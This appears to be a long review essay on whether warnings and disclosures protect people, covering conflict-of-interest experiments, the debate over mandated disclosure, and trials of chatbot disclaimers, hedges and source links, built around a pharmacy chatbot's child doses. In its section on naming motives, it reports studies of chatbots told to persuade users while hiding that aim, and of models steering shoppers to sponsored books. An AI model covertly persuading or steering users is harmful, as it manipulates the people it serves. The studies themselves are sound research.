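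They think advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure for two reasons. Advisers expect people to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty because the other person has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same team, reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, replicated the basic result with 97 pairs of people. Advisers knew that a large grid contained 409 filled dots, while their partners saw only a small corner of it. Disclosure raised the average suggestion from 29 dots too high to 92 too high, and the average guess from 14 too high to 100. The partners evidently took in the warning, because they said they trusted the advice less, but they still guessed much worse than people who hadn't been warned.

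Cain's dissertation also describes an experiment with warnings more like those an AI system might give. It showed 112 students figures for such things as the US population, each 50% too high or too low, and asked for their own estimates. Some students read that the figure came from someone who may have been trying to influence their answer one way or another. Others learned exactly which way that person was pushing. Neither warning made a significant difference, and the students' estimates moved towards the figures they had seen. This suggests that a notice may do little if it appears only after the chatbot has given a dose, because the parent has already seen a number.

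In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply to three experiments that other researchers have used to defend disclosure. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advice, and Sunita Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In Koch and Schmidt's game, for example, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, and feedback often exposed anyone who had gone outside it. A doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes her own advice, and nobody can prove that another drug would have been better.

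The reply is persuasive about doctors, although Cain is defending his own earlier work. It is less persuasive about a chatbot that states doses, because anyone can check them against the packet. Where mistakes are that easy to prove, disclosure might work as well as its defenders hope. Competition for clients might also help. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and suggest that such competition may make mandatory disclosure by advisers unnecessary.

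Not all of this carries over to AI. Cain and Banker describe how patients sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing would look like an insult, but this pressure eases when they can leave quietly, as chatbot users can. Software doesn't feel guilt that a warning could relieve, but the people who decide whether a chatbot is good enough to release do, and they might accept a higher error rate once the warning is in place. This is speculation, but the coin jar results give some reason to worry about it.

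### The dispute over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the problem extends well beyond conflicts of interest. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), which they later expanded into the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, calls legally required disclosure perhaps the most common and least successful form of regulation in American law. Their main examples include informed consent, mortgage papers, and online terms of service.

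In their view, disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to identify the right information, companies have to explain it well, and people have to read it, understand it and use it. Many people read poorly, and many don't want to make the decision at all. A form that covers everything is too long to absorb. Even if each form were short, people would face too many to attend to them all.

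Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording can solve this, because the choices themselves are complicated. They also think disclosure does harm because it is cheap and offends nobody, so lawmakers choose it over rules that might protect people. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, likewise observed that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure.

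Richard Craswell, another law professor, replied in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) that critics were using the wrong test. Some disclosures are meant to help people choose among existing products, but others are meant to give sellers a reason to improve their products, and these can succeed even if most buyers never understand them. In 2006, the United States began requiring food labels to state the amount of trans fat, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. Blood levels of trans fat in white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Local restaurant bans and bad publicity also contributed, but the recipe changes benefited even shoppers who never read a label.

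Sah and Loewenstein have experimental evidence for the same idea. In their second experiment, advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest that could earn them more. Of those who knew their partners would not hear about the conflict, 63% accepted it, compared with 33% of those who would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average suggestion was therefore 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35% of partners guessed correctly instead of 14%. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when nothing would be disclosed, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary.

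Disclosure helped in these experiments because the advisers could give something up. An AI company can't choose to have no errors, but it can often fix a particular fault.

Ryan Bubb made a different objection in *TMI?* (2015), a review of the book. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had collected many bad disclosures, but Bubb thought this did not show that every design must fail. He considered the best design still an open question, which evidence on particular disclosures should settle.

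Bubb seems right to doubt that informing people is hopeless, since that claim is hard to reconcile with the trials of decision aids. But the trials don't refute Ben-Shahar and Schneider, because researchers designed those aids carefully for people facing one serious decision. It is much easier for a law to make a company disclose information than to make it do so that well. The usual disclaimer under a chatbot looks far more like the disclosures Ben-Shahar and Schneider attack than like a decision aid.

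### Four combinations of understanding and behaviour

Some studies in medicine and public health found that people both understood more and changed their behaviour. Others found only better understanding, only changed behaviour, or neither. "Understanding" is a loose term here because the researchers measured different things, from knowledge of treatment options to beliefs about the risk of smoking.

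| | Behaviour or care changed | Behaviour or care did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding improved** | Decision aids (Stacey and colleagues): knowledge rose by 11.9 points in 100, and more choices matched people's informed values | Swiss planning trial (*Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*): relatives or doctors more often knew the patient's wishes, but these were no more often fulfilled, except for place of care |
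| **Understanding did not clearly improve** | Pictorial cigarette warnings (Brewer and colleagues): perceived likelihood of harm stayed the same, but quit attempts were more common, at 40% against 34% | SUPPORT (Connors and colleagues): doctors were not clearly better at knowing patients' wishes, and care stayed the same |

The genetic-risk trials aren't in the table because the reviewers didn't assess what participants understood. To avoid the same gap, the pharmacy manager should use her online test to record both whether parents understand the notice and whether they check the dose. If they understand but don't check, she should make checking easier instead of rewriting the notice again. If they check doses more often but can't explain why, she can leave the wording alone, as long as the doses they check include the incorrect ones.

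## Testing whether warned users rely on AI differently

Suppose a father asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much syrup to give his daughter, and it answers 5 ml when the right dose is 2.5 ml. He has read the notice, so he checks the answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. It says yes, and he gives her 5 ml. The manager's test would count him as having understood the notice and checked the dose, although his daughter got twice the right amount.

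To catch such cases, the manager has to measure more than whether users check the AI's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use chatbots and similar tools to get something done. It separates doubt, verification and reliance, which researchers often confuse. It also separates attempted from successful verification, since someone can look for an error and not find it.

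| What to measure | In the father's case | How the manager could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | He suspects that 5 ml may be wrong | Ask him how likely the answer is to be right |
| Attempted verification | He consults something besides the answer | Record whether he opens the picture of the packet or calls the pharmacist |
| Successful verification | He discovers that the dose should be 2.5 ml | Ask him what he found |
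| Reliance | He gives 5 ml | Ask him to measure out the dose he would give |

Doubt doesn't always lead to checking. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 people used a language model for tasks such as planning a trip, and researchers planted plausible falsehoods in its answers. Some of those who relied most on the model hesitated over a falsehood but accepted it anyway. A parent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct dose without checking it.

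All 18 studies in the review's table measure reliance, but only six measure verification and two measure doubt. If a warning has no effect in a study that measures only reliance, nobody can tell whether people never doubted the AI's answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and logged the other sites they visited. Three of the six answers were wrong. Some people looked things up every time and others never did, and this depended more on how they already felt about chatbots than on the answer they were shown. People who consulted a second AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not, so the number of web searches would have been a poor measure of successful verification. The experiment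 did not test a warning, but it suggests that a notice has to overcome fairly settled habits.

### Relying less and relying better

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A warning can easily reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. Researchers have to show people both right and wrong advice to tell whether they are using it better or just using less of it.

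Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did this by having people answer each question alone, showing them a language model's advice, and letting them answer again. They counted only the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, because someone who agrees with the advice from the start has no decision to make. They then worked out what share of the good advice people followed and what share of the bad advice they rejected. From these they calculated a single figure:

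appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. A higher ratio means that they are better at telling the two apart.

Suppose users follow 60 of 100 good answers and 50 of 100 bad ones, a ratio of 1.2. After the company adds a warning, they follow 48 of the good answers and 40 of the bad ones. They have become a fifth less likely to follow any answer, good or bad, so the ratio is still 1.2 (48 ÷ 40). The company could report the fall in over-reliance as a success, but users now make slightly fewer right decisions. Before the warning, they followed 60 good answers and rejected 50 bad ones, making 110 right decisions out of 200. Afterwards, they followed 48 good answers and rejected 60 bad ones, making 108.

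The ratio can mislead too. A user who follows 6 of 100 good answers and 2 of 100 bad ones has a ratio of 3.0, although she ignores 94 of the good answers. Studies that report the ratio should therefore also report the two shares used to calculate it.

This example has equal numbers of good and bad answers, as many experiments do, but a real chatbot is usually right more often. If 980 of 1,000 answers are right and people behave as in the example, the warning stops them from following 2 bad answers and about 118 good ones. That may be acceptable if they check those 118 answers on a packet, which takes a minute, but not if they give up and leave a child untreated. As models improve, the warning stops people from following more good answers for each bad one, so a general warning that made sense for an older chatbot may do more harm than good with a newer one.

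### Trials of general warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. After each choice, students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis and could switch. Half the students also saw OpenAI's usual warning, prominently displayed. Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

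The title slightly overstates the result. The students trusted ChatGPT little to begin with, giving its advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research of this kind, so a warning could not reduce their trust much. The trial also couldn't rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of switching diagnoses. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, no student who switched was clearly wrong, so the experiment measured how much advice students took but can't show whether a warning helps people catch errors.

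Students who kept their own diagnosis gave a reason for disagreeing with ChatGPT more often if they had seen the warning (60% versus 51%). The difference could be due to chance, but it might mean that the warning prompted some thought without changing any decisions.

Bo and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar message. They recruited 400 Americans online and asked each of them to answer two hard logic questions from the law school entrance exam and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans. GPT-4o gave the participants advice, which the researchers arranged to be good on some questions and bad on others. For some participants, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the full context.

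The table compares participants who saw the reminder with those who saw the same advice without it. Participants could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues measured reliance in the jar task in three ways.

| Task, and what counted as following | Good advice followed, without → with disclaimer | Bad advice followed, without → with disclaimer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
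| Logic: switched to the advised answer | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 1.17 → 1.62 |
| Jars: moved at all towards the advice | 91% → 91% | 85% → 78% | 1.07 → 1.17 |
| Jars: moved more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 1.32 → 1.38 |
| Jars: adopted it almost entirely | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% | 1.45 → 1.91 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less of the bad advice and, if anything, more of the good. The improvement in the ratio was statistically significant, which was not true of any other message Bo and colleagues tried. The ratio also rose on the jar questions, but by amounts that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a reminder to verify only helps people who have some way to do so. They can reread a logic argument and find the flaw, but they can't count chickpeas hidden behind other chickpeas.

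Summaries of the paper tend to leave out this mixed result. Bo and colleagues write in their abstract that the interventions "generally fail to improve appropriate reliance", which is true of the whole set but omits the disclaimer's success on logic. Blanchard and colleagues repeat that conclusion and call the paper the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is an odd reading, because the disclaimer did change behaviour, and Bo and colleagues didn't set out to measure awareness.

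It would be just as wrong to rely heavily on the good result. Testing three designs on two tasks gives six chances of a fluke. Even if none of the designs worked, at least one result this strong would turn up about one time in five. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve people's final scores. Participants had to answer alone first, which probably made them more careful than ordinary users, who may not have an opinion before they ask the AI.

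Participants' confidence poorly reflected how well they had done. On the logic questions, it rose more, on average, when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. The disclaimer group did somewhat better, as the only group whose confidence rose less when they followed bad advice than when they followed good advice.

Other trials have measured opinions or intentions, which are further from what people do. In October 2023, German researchers showed 508 adults a conversation with an invented chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that nobody knew where the chatbot got its information and that the information might be of poor quality. The two groups gave the chatbot and its statements similar trust ratings. More than half of all participants later failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's sources, but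 leaving them out didn't change the result. The chatbot's statements were correct, so participants who believed them despite the disclaimer weren't making a mistake.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested a change closer to a redesign. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half saw the answers with source labels and a short message saying that the answer might be incomplete and advising them to check it with an authoritative source or a professional.

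On a seven-point scale, these participants' intention to verify the answer averaged 4.72, compared with 4.41 in the other group. Their intention to rely on it averaged 4.97, compared with 5.03, a difference that could be due to chance. More of them opened a panel of source information when one was available (42% against 27%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So they said they would check more but not that they would rely less, which is a good result if the answers are right. The researchers deliberately wrote cautious answers with no errors, so the experiment can't show whether the redesign helps anyone reject a wrong one.

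Intentions also tend to change more than behaviour, as Sheeran and colleagues found for health. The source labels had names such as "authoritative source A" that didn't refer to real sources. A company that copied this design without adding real sources might make more people feel that someone had already done the checking.

These trials don't show that general warnings never work. They were too small to rule out modest effects, and the one that measured reliance on both good and bad advice found some benefit on one of its two tasks. But nobody has yet shown that a fixed warning reliably helps people reject wrong answers, and it would be unwise to base a safety plan on that one result.

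### Hedges, explanations and sources

A message attached to one answer can at least show people which answer to doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly people react to such wording. Participants saw the opening of an answer to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

| How the answer begins | Share who relied on it |
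|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Hardly any warnings in medicine have an effect this large. But participants saw only those opening words, as in Rathi and colleagues' experiment. The result shows that people understand hedges and will act on them when there is no competing information, but not that they would do the same with a full answer that sounded plausible. Two thirds of people relied on "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to certainty, so an answer without a hedge may seem nearly as safe as one that claims to be right.

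Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedges in a more realistic setting in 2024. People answered medical questions with help from what looked like an AI search engine and could also consult other sources. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This suggests that admitting doubt works better when it clearly refers to the system's own knowledge rather than the state of medical science.

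According to Yazan and colleagues, however, people in that experiment who had the AI looked things up less often than people without it, and did worse. How much worse they did depends on how often the researchers made the AI wrong, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about any current chatbot. The result is still a good reason to include a group with no AI, because hedges may make a chatbot safer and still leave people worse off than they would have been with a search engine, as they were in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

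All of this assumes that the hedges appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Researchers controlled the wording in both experiments, but Tao and colleagues found that when models generate their own wording, they have often hedged correct and incorrect answers about equally. If a chatbot hedges at random, people who react strongly to hedges will reject good answers as often as bad ones, and they would be better off not noticing the hedges.

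Bo and colleagues tested a visual hedge that coloured words red if GPT-4o had assigned them a low probability, with stronger red for the least likely. On the logic questions, this reduced the share of bad advice people followed from 56% to 38%, a bigger drop than the disclaimer produced. The share of good advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 52%, though that drop could have been chance. The ratio between the two shares didn't improve significantly. People also found the advice less helpful and spent longer on it. One problem may be that a word's probability doesn't show whether the fact is right. A model can assign a low probability to "infant" because "child" would also fit, and a high probability to the wrong dose.

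Explanations can make people worse at judging an AI's answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, even when the answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar for longer explanations. An explanation for a wrong dose can sound as sensible as one for the right dose. Explanations did help when people noticed contradictions in them, but a company can't reasonably add contradictions on purpose, and better models probably produce fewer of them.

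Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on incorrect ones. A company should want both effects, and none of Bo and colleagues' messages clearly achieved both. Blanchard and colleagues think sources helped because they make an answer easier to check, whereas explanations only make it feel complete.

That seems right, and it fits the medical finding that removing obstacles changes behaviour more than teaching people does. The pharmacy's chatbot should therefore show the relevant line of the packet leaflet next to the dose. The father in the example would then have seen "2.5 ml" without having to look for it. But the link has to lead to a document that contains the dose. If the chatbot invents sources, or cites real ones that don't support its answer, people who are reassured by the link and don't open it will be worse off.

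### Naming the weakness or the motive

A company can also tell people in advance where its system fails. The pharmacy manager has been drafting this kind of targeted disclosure. In the main experiment on it, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of how an AI system behaved on particular kinds of cases. They argue that a description should tell people when to overrule the system and what to do instead, be simple enough to remember, and cover only failures that are common or have serious consequences.

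The manager's draft about children's doses meets all of these conditions fairly well, but a notice listing all forty faults would fail the last two.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of classification task, including recognising birds in photographs and spotting fake reviews. If a person knows that a system tends to mistake one bird for another, she can look for the feature that distinguishes them and correct the label herself. But a parent who knows that a chatbot is unreliable about doses still has to look up the correct dose elsewhere. The approach therefore looks promising for chatbots, but researchers still need to test it on them.

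Companies that write targeted disclosures assume people will check an answer more carefully once they know it belongs to a risky category. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared a risky category with a safe one. The manager could make this comparison in the online test she has already planned by giving each parent one answer about a child's dose and one about hay fever. If the notice leads parents to check both equally often, it is working as a general warning, even though it names a specific weakness.

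Some users need to know what a system is meant to achieve more than where it goes wrong. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in late July 2026, the week before the EU began requiring that people be told when they are dealing with AI. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. It ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a current model, and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal. Everyone rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the discussion.

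| What people saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. It failed because it told people nothing new, since at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The standard warning that a chatbot can make mistakes may now have a similar problem, at least for regular users.

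Disclosing the aim roughly halved the chatbot's influence. People also argued with it more in their heads and thought worse of the campaign behind it, though they weren't noticeably angrier. The researchers can't tell which part of the disclosure caused these effects, because participants learned all at once that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, how it would do so, and that it had been told to hide its purpose. That last detail would make most people wary, and a more ordinary statement of purpose might have less effect.

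These results differ from those of the coin-jar experiments, where disclosure backfired partly because the advisers knew about it and exaggerated more. Here the chatbot had no information about what people had read, so it couldn't adjust. A real campaign could adjust, and might well write more aggressive instructions for its chatbot if a law forced it to disclose its aim.

Halving persuasion also may not have improved people's opinions. Nobody checked whether the chatbot's claims were true, so some people may have resisted a good argument. The experiment shows that people relied on the chatbot less, but not whether their reliance was more appropriate, in Bo and colleagues' terms. That matters less if the purpose of disclosure is to respect people, who are surely entitled to know that someone has instructed a chatbot to change their minds.

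Disclosure had much less effect in research on shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two studies with 2,012 participants and five leading models, some of which steered people towards sponsored books. Labels like those on shopping websites seemed too weak to make people aware of the steering. Even after the researchers explained what the system had done, the vast majority kept the book they had chosen, and only about 5% changed their view of it.

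The two experiments differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but timing is a likely reason for the different results. The British participants knew the chatbot's aim before it made its first argument, whereas the shoppers got the full explanation after they chose. Choosing a book is also fairly harmless, and a shopper who likes her book may not care why she picked it. If the pharmacy's chatbot ever recommends the chain's own cough syrup, the manager should tell customers about the connection before the recommendation appears, and in plainer words than "sponsored".

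### Trained doctors and better-informed patients

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives some reason to doubt that longer education would work better than short messages. The study involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and their usual reference sources, and they were free to ignore either.

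Half the doctors had access to the model's ordinary recommendations. The other half had access to recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

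The average gap of 14 points across all six cases understates the harm on the three with planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The doctors had relevant knowledge, access to other sources and far more warning than chatbot users are likely to get.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost, say, 40 points on the flawed cases instead of 28. To find out, researchers would need to give the same flawed advice to doctors without the training. The trial also planted errors in half the cases, which is more than a doctor would normally see, and it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Better models make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to think their mistakes are easier to spot, and doctors who rarely see an error may get out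 of the habit of checking.

Patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, reacted much more strongly to information about a different AI tool, a scribe that some doctors there use to record conversations with patients and draft the medical notes. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients who had experience of such tools. When given a brief description, 84 (81.6%) consented, but only 57 (55.3%) did when the description detailed the AI features, where the data would be stored and which companies were involved.

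The few extra sentences had a big effect. At least 27 people who accepted the scribe on the short description would have refused it on the longer one, so the added details were material to them in the sense of *Canterbury*. The other answers suggest that this was because patients cared about who had access to their data. Nearly all considered it important to know where the audio went and who could listen to it, and 59.2% didn't want the company that makes the tool to have their data.

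However, the added details did not cover how often the scribe makes mistakes. The study shows that people may change their minds when they learn about privacy and commercial interests, but it can't be used to predict how they would react to an error rate. It also wasn't a randomised trial. The same patients seem to have given both answers, and seeing a second, longer description may itself have made some of them suspicious. More than four fifths had a college degree, so they may have understood the details better than most patients would.

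Refusing in a survey is also easier than refusing in a consulting room. One of the New York doctors asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused an AI scribe after seeing a sign or hearing a short explanation. Kaiser's patients may have been happier with the tool, but much of the difference probably comes from how little they were told and who was asking.

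The New York patients had a much easier task than the doctors in Pakistan. They could act on what they had learned just by saying no. The doctors had to work out which of several plausible recommendations was wrong, and knowing that some might be wrong didn't help them do that. A parent with a possibly wrong dose is in the doctors' position if she has to judge the answer herself, but closer to the patients' if she only has to follow an instruction in the notice to use the packet instead.

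The study also shows why companies might prefer to say little. A hospital that counted how many patients accepted the scribe would conclude that the longer description failed. But if the purpose was to get valid permission, the longer description did better, because it revealed that 27 people's agreement depended on not knowing something they cared about.

### Seeing the same warning every day

Nearly everyone in these experiments saw the warning for the first time, or a few times within an hour, but real users may see it thousands of times. People tend to respond less to something that keeps appearing without consequence, which is called habituation. Bo and colleagues expect habituation to weaken their disclaimer, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the same for disclosing a chatbot's aim, but neither team tested this.

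Doctors face the same problem with hospital software that warns them about possible allergies and drug interactions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the alerts were irrelevant and doctors were right to override them, so habituation doesn't explain all of the overrides. But a doctor who has dismissed many irrelevant alerts is likely to dismiss the next one without reading it.

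A fixed warning under a chatbot's answers is a false alarm even more often. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 1,000 answers a week. Of the 200 about children's doses, 10 are wrong, and of the other 800, another 10 are wrong. A warning under every answer appears 50 times for each error. A warning only under children's doses appears 20 times for each error, so people have somewhat more reason to take it seriously, but half the errors carry no warning. Showing the warning less often helps people keep noticing it, but only on the answers it still covers.

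*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that people already pay less attention to AI disclaimers because they are used to them, and that some take disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The study had only 52 participants, most of them highly educated. Each read about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI, with a disclaimer in one of several positions or no disclaimer. They rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

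The evidence for habituation is very weak. Participants rated the influence of a banner above the AI texts at 3.11, compared with 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. Todkar takes this as a sign that people ignore banners, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to support that conclusion. It is also hard to know what people meant when they rated the influence of a nonexistent disclaimer above the middle of the scale. The same problem appears in other studies, including Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where 29.5% of people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one. People seem to expect warnings under AI text so strongly that they report them even when there are none, which is another reason not to ask users whether a notice influenced them.

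The idea that people read warnings as honesty comes from written comments. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased confidence in it. That reaction is reasonable toward a person, because a friend who admits when she doesn't know something is more believable when she says she does. But she earns that trust by admitting doubt at the right moments, whereas a disclaimer repeated under every chatbot answer doesn't show which answers are doubtful.

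Todkar found no average increase in trust in AI text from a disclaimer, and Yu and colleagues found that a disclaimer slightly lowered perceived trustworthiness, from 5.39 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. The honesty of a warning may increase trust in some people, but there is no good evidence yet that this outweighs the caution a warning produces in others.

The pharmacy manager could test for both problems by showing the notice to a random half of her customers for two months and comparing the two halves in the first and last weeks, using people who have asked about several doses. In each of those weeks, she would need to count how many wrong doses parents caught and how many right ones they rejected. If the notice works in the first week but not in the eighth, she would have wrongly concluded from an hour-long experiment that it was a success.

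## Protecting users where disclosure is not enough

If the pharmacy's notice stops working after eight weeks, little else will prevent a father from giving his daughter the wrong dose. A patient who misunderstands a consent form is better protected, because medicine has never relied on patients' understanding to keep treatment safe.

### What protects patients who don't understand

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker has to show a regulator that it works and is acceptably safe. American law has required evidence that drugs work since 1962, and a company can't replace that evidence with a warning that the drug may not work. The doctor who prescribes the drug needs a licence, which a medical board can take away. If a doctor's carelessness injures a patient, the patient can sue even after giving full consent. Jerry Canterbury, for example, sued for negligent treatment as well as for the failure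 to inform him.

Hospitals have tried to avoid negligence claims by having patients sign waivers. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a patient had to sign to be admitted.

Someone who asks a general chatbot about a rash has much less protection. Regulators review software sold for diagnosis, but usually not chatbots sold for general use. A chatbot also has no professional licence that could be revoked, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes some recent lawsuits alleging that chatbots practise medicine or law without one. Of medicine's three protections, liability applies best to chatbots, but a court can usually help only after the harm has happened.

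### Disclosure as an excuse

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that companies can't fill this gap with more disclosure. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a surgeon cuts someone who has agreed to it. But hospitals don't base their rules for sterilising an operating room on each patient's consent, because everyone there needs it done properly. Spector-Bagdady and London think the same applies to evidence that an AI tool is safe, effective and fair.

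A patient can decline a mental health chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, but typically neither she nor her doctor can opt out of software that warns staff about sepsis. In both cases, the hospital should have enough evidence that the tool works before it asks which uses need the patient's permission.

Cohen thought doctors' legal duty to disclose AI might be strongest when they lack good grounds for trusting it. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that a patient would want to know, but they go further. They argue that if a doctor has credible reason to think a tool is faulty, asking the patient's permission doesn't justify using it.

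Their argument is harder to apply to Cohen's example of breast cancer software trained on data from too few African-American women. Telling African-American patients about the problem doesn't make the software fair, but withdrawing it could leave them worse off.

A natural reply is that adults may accept known risks from tools they choose. Most of us don't think anyone should stop people from riding motorcycles or climbing mountains. Spector-Bagdady and London themselves quote the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who wrote that the right to autonomy should be stronger the more private a choice is. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own sore back makes a fairly private choice, and she may have no affordable doctor to ask instead.

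There is some evidence that disclosure helps people make such choices. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people delegate decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, enough to offset a doubling in their number, but it helped less when most of the systems were poor. So the freedom to choose is most useful when someone has already kept the worst products off the market.

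The reply also works only if the user knows the risk and is the one who bears it. A user who reads only that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't know how often it gets doses wrong, and the father in the pharmacy example is risking his daughter's health. Even a motorcyclist who accepts the danger of riding hasn't agreed to faulty brakes. It seems fair for a company to ask users to accept the risk that remains after it has done what it reasonably can, but not to accept a serious fault that it knows about and could fix.

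### When to stop relying on a warning

The person drafting the disclosure can apply this by asking four questions about each kind of answer the system gives. How badly could a wrong answer hurt someone? Would the user notice the error in time? How hard would it be to check the answer? What could the user do instead of relying on it?

If the worst likely outcome is minor, a warning is enough, and the company may not need one. If serious harm is possible, a warning can work only if users can spot the error themselves or easily check the answer against another source in time to avoid the harm. Otherwise, the company should change what the system does.

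| | A recipe suggestion | Advice on chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Usually a spoiled dinner | Possibly death within hours |
| Can the user detect an error? | Often, by reading or tasting | No, a heart attack can feel like indigestion |
| Cost of checking | A minute with another recipe | Hospital tests, and waiting is dangerous |
| Alternative | A cookbook | An ambulance |
| What the company should do | Rely on a short warning | Give emergency advice before anything else |

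Disclosure is not enough for some recipes. Home-canned beans can cause botulism, and nobody can see or taste the toxin. Someone with a nut allergy may not recognise an unfamiliar ingredient. The company should therefore sort answers by what could go wrong, not by topic. It should also distinguish a man who has chest pain now, and may need an ambulance, from a student writing an essay about angina.

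For the man with chest pain, the worst design is a reassuring answer with a warning underneath. He probably wants to believe he has indigestion, and the warning leaves him to decide whether he does. False reassurance could kill him, which is far worse than an unnecessary evening in hospital. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor who survived a massive blood clot in the lungs, which can also cause chest pain, is suing OpenAI, alleging that its advice led him to delay care. No court has ruled on his claim.

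When a user has no good alternative to the system, for example because the nearest doctor is three hours away, a warning may only make her anxious about an answer she has to rely on anyway. But refusing to answer could be even worse. She needs a better answer or a way to reach a person.

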